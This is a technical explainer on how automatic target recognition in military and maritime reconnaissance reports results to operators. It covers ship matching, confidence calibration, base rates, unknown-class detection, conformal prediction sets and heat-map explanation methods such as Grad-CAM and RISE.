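# Explaining image recognition and matching results in autonomous military and maritime reconnaissance

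## What the system reports and what the operator decides

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military term for software that finds objects in sensor data and names them. The data may come from a drone's camera, a radar satellite, an uncrewed boat or a submarine's periscope. These sensors produce more imagery than people have time to look at, so software often examines it first, and sometimes no person looks at it at all. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described a label that his agency now puts on image intelligence made entirely by machine. Such products circulate at the highest levels of the US government, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

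The operator is the person who receives a recognition or matching result during a mission and has to act on it or pass it on. The result may be a box on a screen with a label and a number beside it, or just a pair of coordinates. Whether the operator can check it depends on how the software processed the image and how much of that information the message includes.

### From the sensor to the message

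The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the basic ATR design as a detector followed by a classifier. The detector picks out whatever stands out from the background. The classifier then rejects false detections and assigns a category to the rest.

Today both components are usually neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by repeatedly running labelled example images through it, comparing its output with the correct labels, and shifting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down a rule such as "a patrol boat has a gun on the foredeck". People ask for explanations because whatever separates a patrol boat from a trawler is spread across the numbers, where no one can simply read it.

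The detector takes in the whole frame and outputs a rectangle around each probable object. The object is then called a contact, meaning something the system is tracking or reporting, whether or not it has been identified. The software cuts out the rectangle and passes only this small crop, called the image chip, to the next stage. The chip may leave out the harbour wall, the wake and the ship alongside. Resizing the chip can also remove information about the object's size. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-modal Ship Re-Identification via Optical and SAR Imagery* that most matching networks resize every chip to one standard format, so a launch and a freighter fill the same space. The researchers had to add each ship's length and width back as a separate input.

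The classifier gives the image chip a score for each label in its training data, and the screen shows the label with the highest score. The classifier can only choose from those labels, so a vessel of any other type still appears under one of them.

To identify a particular ship and not just its type, the software searches a gallery of reference images for the one most like the new chip. It compares embeddings because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would fail whenever the light or the angle changed. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from an image, and similar images have embeddings that are close together.

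Wang and colleagues built a system of this kind for satellite images of ships, some of them ordinary optical pictures and some from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image from microwave echoes and works at night and through cloud. Their network turns each ship into 768 numbers. Part of its training uses images in threes: an anchor image *a*, another image *p* of the same ship, and an image *n* of a different ship. The network incurs the penalty

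max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0 )

where d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The penalty falls to zero once the wrong ship lies farther from the anchor than the right one by at least the margin. To match a new image afterwards, the software measures its distance to every image in the gallery and sorts the results.

The test gallery held 593 images, showing the 88 ships that the researchers searched for and 163 others that they added as distractors. The top-ranked image showed the right ship in 65.9% of searches, and the right ship appeared in the first ten images in 85.8%. When the new image was optical and the gallery held only radar images, the top-ranked image was right in 33.8% of searches. With a new radar image and only optical images in the gallery, it was right in 29.9%. The test conditions were also fairly easy, because every ship searched for was in the gallery.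 An operator at sea can't assume this, and the system ranks an image first even when the right ship is missing from the gallery.

Training data for such systems is still limited. *Multi-Scale Correlation-Aware Transformer for Maritime Vessel Re-Identification* (2025) reviews three earlier ship datasets, with 107, 163 and 1,248 individual vessels, and describes vessel matching as well behind the matching of pedestrians and cars. The same kind of embedding used for matching can also be used to detect and describe vessels. In *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026), researchers convert radar patches of 264 by 264 pixels into embeddings and train small models on them for both tasks.

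The system's final output is a report. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, it gives at least the contact's position in the image, its latitude and longitude, the categories that the software assigned and an estimated probability for each. The report can hold much more, but the mission and the bandwidth often allow the system to send only part of it. The basic items in Cursor-on-Target, a popular message format, are "what", "when" and "where", but not "why".

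According to the chapter, the software and the operator generally receive different versions of the sensor data. The software might process 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, or about 16,000 shades of grey, while the operator watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits, or 256 shades, with graphics drawn over the picture. With radar, the operator sees only the strength of the echo, while the software may have the full signal. So when an operator finds nothing on the screen to support a label, the evidence may still have been in the data.

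### Detection, classification, identification

A single line of a report can make three different claims without distinguishing them. Detection is the claim that an object is there, classification is the claim that it is of a certain type, and identification is the claim that it is a particular individual object. The ATR chapter calls identification "fingerprinting" and gives the example of the one car that has the bombers in it. Many writers use "identify" loosely to mean naming a type.

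Suppose a satellite images a tanker at anchor off Port Said on a Monday. By the time it passes over again on Wednesday, that tanker has sailed and another of the same length has anchored a few hundred metres from the old spot. The software would be correct to report a vessel or a tanker on Wednesday, but wrong to report Monday's tanker, even though everything visible about the ship matches.

*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that ran vessel detection and matching on board a small satellite, CogniSAT-6. On the first pass, the software marks the pixels that belong to ships and stores each ship's position, length and width. On the second pass, it pairs the new ships with the stored ones in the way that minimises the total mismatch in distance and size. It then drops pairs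 that do not fit the general shift between the two images or whose sizes differ by more than 20%. Ships under 60 metres do not count. Apart from size, the software does not compare the ships' appearance, with an embedding or otherwise.

The researchers scored the matches using the identity signals that ships broadcast by radio. They called a match "Real" if both detections carried the same ship's identifier, and "Valid" if it was at least a similar ship in a similar place. In one pair of images, the precision (the share of matches that were correct) was 0.92 by the "Valid" standard and 0.42 by the stricter "Real" standard. Some of that gap comes from measurement, since many ships in crowded anchorages broadcast nothing and nobody could confirm or rule out their matches. But the researchers also attributed it to ships of the same type using the same anchorages, as in the case of the two tankers.

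The swap does no harm when the operator is counting ships at an anchorage, but it is about the worst possible error when the operator is following one suspect tanker. To save bandwidth, CogniSAT-6 sends down only the ships it could not match after the second pass, on the assumption that a matched ship has not moved. If Wednesday's tanker were wrongly matched, the system would send no message, and the operator would go on believing that Monday's tanker was still there. Castro Traba and colleagues list embeddings of the ships' appearance as future work, to give a further check on each match.

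### The submarine and the whaler

Classification can go wrong in its own ways. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, traces a hypothetical case through to an order. A submarine is on a surveillance mission in an area where enemy warships are unlikely but possible. Its optronic mast, a periscope that uses cameras, scans the whole horizon. The software draws a box around every man-made object and displays the object's distance, class and confidence next to it. Confidence is the number between 0 and 1, often shown as a percentage, that a classifier attaches to a label.

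The scan finds three vessels, which agrees with an earlier sonar scan. The system labels two of them civilian. For the third, its confidence isn't clearly higher for either "civilian" or "military", so the vessel's box is red and a warning appears over the picture. The warning shows the confidence for both labels and explains that wrongly choosing "civilian" could lead to harm to the submarine, while wrongly choosing "military" could lead to harm to civilians. It also includes a note that the officer needs more information before deciding.

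The officer clicks on "analyse", and the software logs the click for later review. A second view opens with a heat map for each of the two labels. A heat map is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most affected a result. The white paper's method makes one by covering random parts of the image and recording how the score changes. Beside the maps, a panel lists the vessel's range, course and speed and shows what could happen next under each label. If the vessel is a fishing boat, it poses no threat of attack, but it is close and heading for the submarine, so a collision rule applies. If it is a warship, the software predicts an attack from the same range, course and speed.

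The map for the military label highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. The officer concludes that the vessel is a whaler, a fishing boat that poses no threat, and orders the submarine to dive to a safe depth to avoid a collision.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also describe how to build such a system from existing parts and give results for one picture. A detector finds the vessels and crops them. A separate classifier, trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of fighting ships from the publisher Jane's, scores each crop. The whaler's highest scores were 28% for "training ship" and 20% for "patrol boat". The heat maps linked the military score to the harpoon and the civilian score to the rigging.

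Neither of the two leading labels is correct. The software was right that a vessel was there but wrong about its type. It classed the vessel as civilian, correctly but narrowly, only because HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB count "training ship" as a "rather civilian" class. That choice is debatable, since many navies run training ships of their own. The error began with the list of labels, which, according to the white paper, does not seem to include whaling boats. Nobody tried to identify the individual vessel, so the officer learned that it was a whaler but not which one, and that was enough for the decision to dive.

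The episode is an illustration, not a trial. It uses a stock photograph that HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB say they chose specifically, and no officer took part. Nobody counted how often a heat map highlights something as telling as a harpoon, or how often a person under pressure draws the right conclusion from it. An officer who had never seen a harpoon gun might have taken it for a weapon, as the classifier in a sense already had. The scenario does show the complete chain from scan to order, including exactly where a person steps in and what that person has to know.

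### Who wants to know, and what

Other people besides the officer have an interest in the third vessel. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. It lists six roles: those who create the system, those who operate it, those who make decisions with its output, those whom the decisions affect, those whose data went into its training, and those who examine it afterwards. One of its scenarios is a military operation to kill or capture a target. Analysts operate the recognition software, a mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal may later examine the system. The target, whom the decision affects, would also want an explanation in order to avoid detection next time, which is a reason to be careful about who receives explanations.

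For reconnaissance images, three readers matter most. The operator needs to know whether a label is right and where to look to check it. Time is short, but the operator usually has the picture and often another sensor, and can zoom in or wait for a better view. The submarine officer is both the operator and the person who decides, two roles that Tomsett and colleagues separate in their military scenario.

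An analyst or commander further along the reporting chain may have only the report. To decide how much weight to give it beside other reports, they need to know how the result was produced, including which sensor took the image and whether a person looked at it. The label used at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is meant to provide part of this information. Whitworth said it shows whether a machine did the analysis of the image itself or only the dissemination, so that commanders can ask further questions. The label does not explain why the software found what it found.

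The last reader is the engineer or investigator, who asks, perhaps months later, why the model produced this output and whether it will do so again. To answer, they need the original data, the model version and a record of what the operator saw and did. The logged click in the submarine is meant for them and is of no use to the officer at the time.

One explanation is unlikely to serve all three. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining three layers of explanation in a single object, from which each recipient could take the part they need. The bottom layer links the explanation to the model's internal states. The middle layer relates features of the input to the output, as a heat map does. The top layer refers to policy and gives grounds for confidence, for example that someone or something has considered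 the alternatives. The idea fits the whaler reasonably well, but the paper illustrated it only with an imagined example, in which video software mistakes a street dance for violence, and did not test it on users.

The division between readers has since appeared in practice. On 6 May 2026 Chris Scolese, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites, gave a speech about AI at an industry symposium. In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World’s Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, Scolese (2026) says that analysts need time to dig into metadata, trace sources and investigate anomalies, while soldiers and first responders need to know at once exactly what bears on their situation. His agency already gives analysts automatic object detection across hundreds of classes in the tools they use every day.

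In the same speech he called explainability "a major concern for us" and "still an open area of research". Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office* quotes a blunter line from the version he delivered, "We must understand how we got to the product." He explained that engineers can test whether the result is right when AI helps to design a satellite or plan its tasks, but may have nothing to test against when it combines sensor data about the world, often in real time and about things that someone has tried to hide.

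Scolese was giving a director's speech to an audience he hoped would help, not presenting a research finding, and he covered far more than image recognition. His description of the problem as unsolved is still significant because his agency uses this software daily. He named testing, continuous monitoring and clear documentation of how each system was developed as remedies. These can establish how often a system is right, but not whether it is right about the one contact on the operator's screen.

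## What a confidence figure means

The confidence beside a label is sometimes, but not always, the chance that the label is right for that contact. Whether a reading of 90% means nine chances in ten depends on the network, the images the engineers used to check it, and how common each kind of vessel is where the sensor is used.

### Where the number comes from

The last layer of a classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into confidences. For K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the confidence in label k is

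p_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K) )

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. Suppose a classifier with three labels produces logits of 2.0 for "cargo ship", 1.0 for "tanker" and 0.1 for "fishing boat". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the confidences are 66%, 24% and 10%.

These figures would add up to 100% for any image, including one of an iceberg or an oil platform, because the formula has no term for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between the logits, so logits of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 would give the same 66%, 24% and 10%. If an object fits every label badly and all its logits are low, the displayed percentages don't show it.

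### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the contacts with a confidence of 0.8, for example, the label should be correct for 80%. To check this, engineers sort test images into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

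ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × | share correct − average confidence |

Here is an invented test with 100 contacts:

| Average confidence | Contacts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%. This average doesn't show that the largest gap is in the top bin, where an operator is least likely to double-check.

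Much of the current work on this problem goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that the larger networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a small network of an older design. The paper's explanation is that a large network soon labels nearly all its training images correctly, after which training can reduce the penalty further only by raising its confidence.

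Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 spreads confidence more evenly across the labels, and a T below 1 concentrates it on the top ones. The labels keep their order, so the top label never changes. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3%.

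Later results are more mixed. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) fitted temperatures to three networks on the same drone images. Two needed a T below 1, meaning their confidence had been too low. On MSTAR, a widely used collection of radar images of military targets, *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that two other standard corrections helped little or made calibration worse.

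Any such correction is also specific to the conditions in which the engineers made it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the test images became less like the training images. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which compares methods for labelling satellite images pixel by pixel, reports a tendency towards overconfidence in cloudy regions.

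### Adding up the whaler's scores

To compare "military" with "civilian", the software has to add up the scores of all the classes in each category. The whaler's two highest scores are 28% for "training ship" (counted as civilian) and 20% for "patrol boat" (military), and the other 52% is spread over the remaining 18 classes. If more than 30 of those 52 points belong to military classes, "military" is ahead even though the highest-scoring class is civilian. That is quite possible with labels taken from a database of fighting ships.

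Temperature affects these figures too. The ratio of two confidences is exp((z_a − z_b)/T), so halving T squares the ratio. Confidences of 28% and 20% have a ratio of 1.4. Halving T raises it to 1.96, which makes "training ship" look almost twice as likely as "patrol boat" from the same image.

Temperature scaling never changes the top label, but it can change which category has the higher total. Suppose the 52% is spread evenly over the 18 classes and 12 of them are military. At the original temperature, "military" leads by 55% to 45%. At half that temperature, "training ship" alone rises to 59%, and "civilian" leads by 63% to 37%. If the officer will act on "military or civilian", the engineers should check the calibration of that summed figure.

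### How rare the target is

Suppose a system reports on 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are military. It flags 18 of the military vessels (90%) and 49 of the 980 civilian ones (5%), so only 18 of the 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct. The system is still useful, since only two of the 933 unflagged contacts are military. But an operator who has read "90% detected, 5% false alarms" in the manual will probably expect flags to be correct more than 27% of the time.

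Suppose the engineers had tested the same system on 500 military and 500 civilian vessels. It would have raised 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 95% of its flags would have been right. A confidence figure of 95% for each flag would then have been perfectly calibrated on the test images but badly wrong on this patrol.

An operator who knows roughly how common military vessels are can correct for this. A military vessel is 18 times as likely to cause a flag as a civilian one is (90% divided by 5%). Before the flag, the odds that a contact is military are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The flag multiplies these odds by 18, giving 18 to 49, which is the same 27% probability. In waters where one contact in five is military, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 18 to 4, and the same flag is right 82% of the time. The weak point is the starting figure. In the submarine scenario, enemy warships are "unlikely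 but possible", which is hard to convert into odds.

Good calibration doesn't make a system useful either. On the same 1,000 contacts, a classifier that labelled every vessel civilian with 98% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would never identify a warship.

### Objects that are not on the list

Low confidence is an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar object, although it did accompany one in the photograph of the whaler, a type apparently missing from the system's labels. The scores were similarly low for several classes, and HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB argue that the system coped with the whaler because it could report this uncertainty.

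*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test on ships. The researchers used two collections of satellite radar images with three types of ship. They trained classifiers on two of the types, then tested them on all three to see whether the missing type received higher uncertainty scores. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

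One of their scores was one minus the top softmax confidence. Another used embeddings instead of softmax. They averaged the embeddings of each known type, and the score was the distance from the new ship's embedding to the nearest average. The table gives the best result from six networks in each case.

| Image collection | Type left out | Softmax | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 63% | 60% |
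| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42% | 66% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46% | 58% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75% | 83% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58% | 48% |

In three of the six cases the softmax figure is below 50%, so in those cases the classifiers tended to be more confident about the ships they had never been trained on. Distance did better in four cases but failed for tankers in OpenSARShip. Even these results are optimistic, because nobody can choose the best network in advance for an unanticipated type of ship. Distance was also poor at catching ordinary mistakes between known types, often doing no better than guessing. A system therefore needs separate checks for ships unlike anything in the training data and ships that could be either of two familiar types.

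Awais and colleagues also trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other, with cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats in both. One network reached 64% accuracy by labelling almost everything a cargo ship. It recognised over 99% of the cargo ships, none of the tankers and almost none of the fishing boats.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied unknown objects that closely resemble a known class, using aircraft types among other images. A new variant of a familiar frigate would presumably be such an object. Classifiers accepted these objects as known with high confidence, and stronger image encoders (the part of the network that produces the embedding) could make this worse. Chen and colleagues check whether there is enough evidence for the specific class the classifier chose, instead of applying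 one threshold to every image. They report that this substantially reduces the false acceptances.

Another approach, OpenMax, adds the missing "none of these" option to the list of classes. According to *OSAD* (2024), it models how far images normally lie from their class in the network's internal features and uses this to adjust the softmax probabilities. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applied OpenMax to radar range profiles, which record the strength of the echo along the line of sight. It obtained an AUROC of 90.5% for unknown targets under jamming, while accepting 99.75% of the known ones. The closed-set data had only three classes, so this is weak evidence of how well the method would work at sea among many kinds of ship.

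The system can use any of these scores to abstain, giving no label when the score crosses a threshold. In the invented calibration test, a system that answered only in the top bin would be right 80% of the time, up from 72% overall, but would leave half the contacts to the operator. How often the system should abstain depends on how many contacts the operator can examine and how serious a wrong label would be. An AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, as Awais and colleagues acknowledge.

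### Prediction sets

When no single label is certain enough, a system can list several. Conformal prediction produces lists that contain the true label at a guaranteed rate, and it works with any classifier, calibrated or not. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s.

The simplest version needs a set of labelled images that were not used in training, say 99. For each image, the engineers calculate one minus the confidence that the classifier gave to the true label, so a high result means that the classifier did badly. They sort the results from low to high and, for a 90% guarantee, take the 90th as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the software then lists, for each new image, every label with a confidence of at least 15% (one minus 0.85).

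If the new image comes from the same mix as the other 99, the result for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is on the list. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that the images were equally likely to have come in any order.

Pourkamali-Anaraki tested this on drone images of seven kinds of scene, including floods, fires and traffic collisions, with only 261 images for setting the threshold. With a target of 90%, the lists averaged 1.6 to 1.8 labels. For a collision in fiery light, the list was "fire" and "traffic collision", an ambiguity a person could resolve with a second look. The lists contained the true label in 89% to 91% of cases on average, but individual runs varied more, and one fell to 83%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*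 (2026) likewise warns that a user who asks for 90% may get closer to 85% in practice.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, stress that the guarantee is an average over many images, and that some kinds of image can fall well below it while others exceed it. It doesn't give the chance that the particular list on the screen contains the correct class. With 20 military vessels among 1,000 contacts, a system could leave "military" off every list and still meet a 98% guarantee. Engineers can require 90% for each class separately, but then they need enough labelled images of every class, including the rare ones, which are usually the ones that matter. As a compromise, *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes averaging the rates of the classes, so that common classes no longer outweigh rare ones.

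The guarantee would have failed completely for the whaler because the classifier had no label for it. At a threshold of 15%, the list would have included "training ship" and "patrol boat", but no threshold could have added the correct label.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, because images from a new sensor, a different sea or a camouflaged fleet are not exchangeable with the old ones. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that adjust the threshold as errors are found. These would be hard to use in reconnaissance, where analysts may learn a contact's true identity weeks later or never.

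### Trials with people

The best evidence that the lists help people comes from a randomised trial with 450 paid participants and three tasks, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). In the image task, people saw an everyday object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 labels. Some had no help, some saw the classifier's top three labels, and some saw a conformal list, which varied in length and averaged 1.7 labels. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the true label about equally often.

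People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with a fixed list of three in all three tasks, though not consistently faster. In the image task they also did better than the classifier alone, but in the two text tasks the classifier alone did better than people with its help. When the classifier was weak on a particular kind of object, people tended to do worse with its lists than without them.

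In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels and many images degraded by blur, snow or frost. On easy degraded images, people who saw only the classifier's top label were right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for people with conformal lists. On hard degraded images where the lists averaged 30 labels, people using them were right 45% of the time, compared with 36% for those shown the top ten labels, 24% for those with no help and 17% for those shown only the top label. On hard degraded images where the lists averaged 91 labels, people using them did no better than people with no help (51% and 52%), and people shown the top label or the top ten did worse.

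The degraded images are the closest of these to a periscope view in bad weather, so the lists' advantage on them is encouraging. But the test conditions were favourable. Degrading the images had removed the formal guarantee, yet the lists for the hard images that Zhang and colleagues selected still contained the true label 90% of the time. They didn't test what happens when that rate falls sharply. The participants also weren't trained observers, and in both trials a wrong answer cost them no more than a small bonus.

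In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) have since used such lists to choose which of several people's answers to combine for each image. This improved accuracy, but the test was a simulation that used answers people had already given.

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, that a list doesn't show how likely each label on it is. An operator can weigh a calibrated probability against the harm each mistake would do, but with a list must find some other way to choose. A list works best for someone who wants to limit the worst outcome and can find an action that is tolerable under every label. An officer deciding whether to fire would have no such action, but the submarine officer arguably did, since diving would have made sense for a fishing boat on a collision course and probably for a warship too.

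## Heat maps for a recognised class

A heat map shows the operator where to look in the picture, which a confidence figure or a list of labels does not. In the submarine scenario, it directed the officer to the whaler's harpoon. But heat maps can be computed in many ways, and different methods can produce different maps for the same ship and the same classifier. One may highlight a radar dome while another highlights the whole vessel.

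### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues describe a still-popular method designed for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image in many successive layers. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid has high values wherever the image contains a certain kind of pattern.

The software first works out how much the score of the chosen class would change if each value in a feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Its average over the grid is the weight of feature map k:

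α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here y is the logit of the class, A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them all up and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat(i, j) = max( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j), 0 )

Suppose there are only two feature maps. One responds to round shapes and has a weight of 0.6, and the other responds to long straight lines and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell that contains a radar dome, the feature maps have values of 3.0 and 0.5, so the heat is 0.6 × 3.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. In a cell on the hull, the values are 0 and 2.0, so the total is −0.4, which the heat map shows as zero because it is negative.

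The heat map is coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used grids of 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which may be more than a whole gun or mast. Replacing negative totals with zero also hides every region that counted against the class. To show those regions, Selvaraju and colleagues propose a second map that reverses the sign of the gradient.

Engineers can use such maps to find faults in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on web images to tell doctors from nurses, but it did worse on new pictures. The maps highlighted faces and hair. Most of the doctors in the training images were men, and nearly all the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in each group, accuracy on the new pictures rose from 82% to 90%. The same check might reveal that a vessel classifier is identifying a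 ship's navy from the harbour in the background.

### RISE

RISE needs no access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of the image, run the classifier on what is left, and repeat this thousands of times. The heat at a pixel is the average class score over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible:

S(x) ≈ ( 1 / (N · p) ) Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(x)

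I is the image and M_i is the i-th mask, which is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it turns black. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel, f is the score of the class, N is the number of masks, and p is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible.

Covering single pixels at random could make the score change erratically, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a random grid of 7 by 7 cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

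Suppose a classifier gives a class a score of 0.9 whenever the ship's radar dome is visible and 0.1 whenever it isn't, and half of the masks leave the dome visible. A pixel on the dome then has a heat of 0.9. A pixel elsewhere has a heat of about 0.5, because only half of the masks that leave it visible also leave the dome visible. If the two scores were 0.51 and 0.49, the dome would have a heat of 0.51 and everything else 0.50. Software that stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest would draw the same bright red dome in both cases, so readers need a scale to see that the dome hardly affects the score in the second case.

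The averages also contain random error because the number of masks is limited. Petsiuk and colleagues show some failures in which the heat map wrongly marks patches of background as important. The whaler's maps were made with the same basic procedure.

### Attention maps

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer mixes the tokens, using attention weights that set how much each token takes from each of the others. An extra token gathers the information for the final label.

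Attention rollout, the simplest map of this kind, multiplies the attention weights through all the layers:

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_{L−1}

A_L is the matrix of attention weights in layer L, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that skips the layer unchanged. The map is the extra token's row in the final matrix. The formula contains no class score, so rollout gives the same map for every label and can't help an operator decide between two labels. Later methods make the map depend on the class, for instance by weighting the attention with gradients of the class score.

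### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, should be kept separate from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

The harpoon map was plausible, but it would have been unfaithful if the classifier's "military" score had come from the colour of the hull and the bow had been warm only by chance. The officer would still have reached the right conclusion, but on the next contact the map might draw attention away from the feature that mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it believing that it describes the model.

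They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random meaningful words when the label is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking maps would go with the correct labels, even though none of the maps would show how the classifier works.

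A related problem with checking a map against a hand-drawn outline of the object is that the model may use evidence outside the outline. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A faithful map would highlight the road and score lower as a result. A ship classifier could similarly rely on the wake or the quay. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about its own tests and treats such outlines only as a proxy for the evidence the model used.

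Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of image.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that need no human judgement. In the deletion test, the software removes pixels step by step, hottest first, by setting them to a constant value such as black. After each step it runs the classifier and records the probability of the class. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the share of pixels removed, from 0 to 1. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall sharply early on, so a low score is good. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a high score is good.

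Karus, Schwenker and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval*, ran both tests on heat maps of warships. In their deletion example, a ship of the Kulmbach class starts with a probability of 0.87. Removing the hottest 4% of the pixels lowers this to 0.13, and the deletion score is 0.025. The insertion example scores 0.814, but this is weaker evidence that the map is good. The blurred image already had a probability of 0.56 before any sharp pixels were restored, so even a poor map would probably have scored well above one half.

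### Results on warships

Karus and colleagues, two of whom work at HENSOLDT, built the Military MARVEL dataset, which has 15,858 images of 137 classes of military vessel. They started with about 90,000 pictures from a website for ship enthusiasts and removed duplicates, night scenes, blurred images and pictures with more than one vessel. A second dataset, from the Jane's database also used for the whaler's classifier, has 5,158 images in 20 classes, including submarines and aircraft.

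The best classifier was 99.7% accurate on Military MARVEL and 65.8% accurate on the Jane's images. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the Jane's categories, which were designed for looking up information rather than for sorting pictures by appearance.

The table shows the average scores of five kinds of heat map. "Sliding window" covers one square of the image at a time. "Class-specific attention" is one of the later transformer methods that use the class score.

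| Method | Deletion, MARVEL (low is good) | Insertion, MARVEL (high is good) | Deletion, Jane's | Insertion, Jane's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.035 | 0.819 | 0.154 | 0.745 |
| Sliding window | 0.048 | 0.798 | 0.175 | 0.690 |
| Class-specific attention | 0.040 | 0.785 | 0.161 | 0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.756 | 0.192 | 0.593 |
| Attention rollout | 0.182 | 0.674 | 0.243 | 0.517 |

RISE ranks first in every column. Its lead over Grad-CAM on the deletion test is large, but its lead over class-specific attention (0.035 against 0.040) is small compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.03 for both methods).

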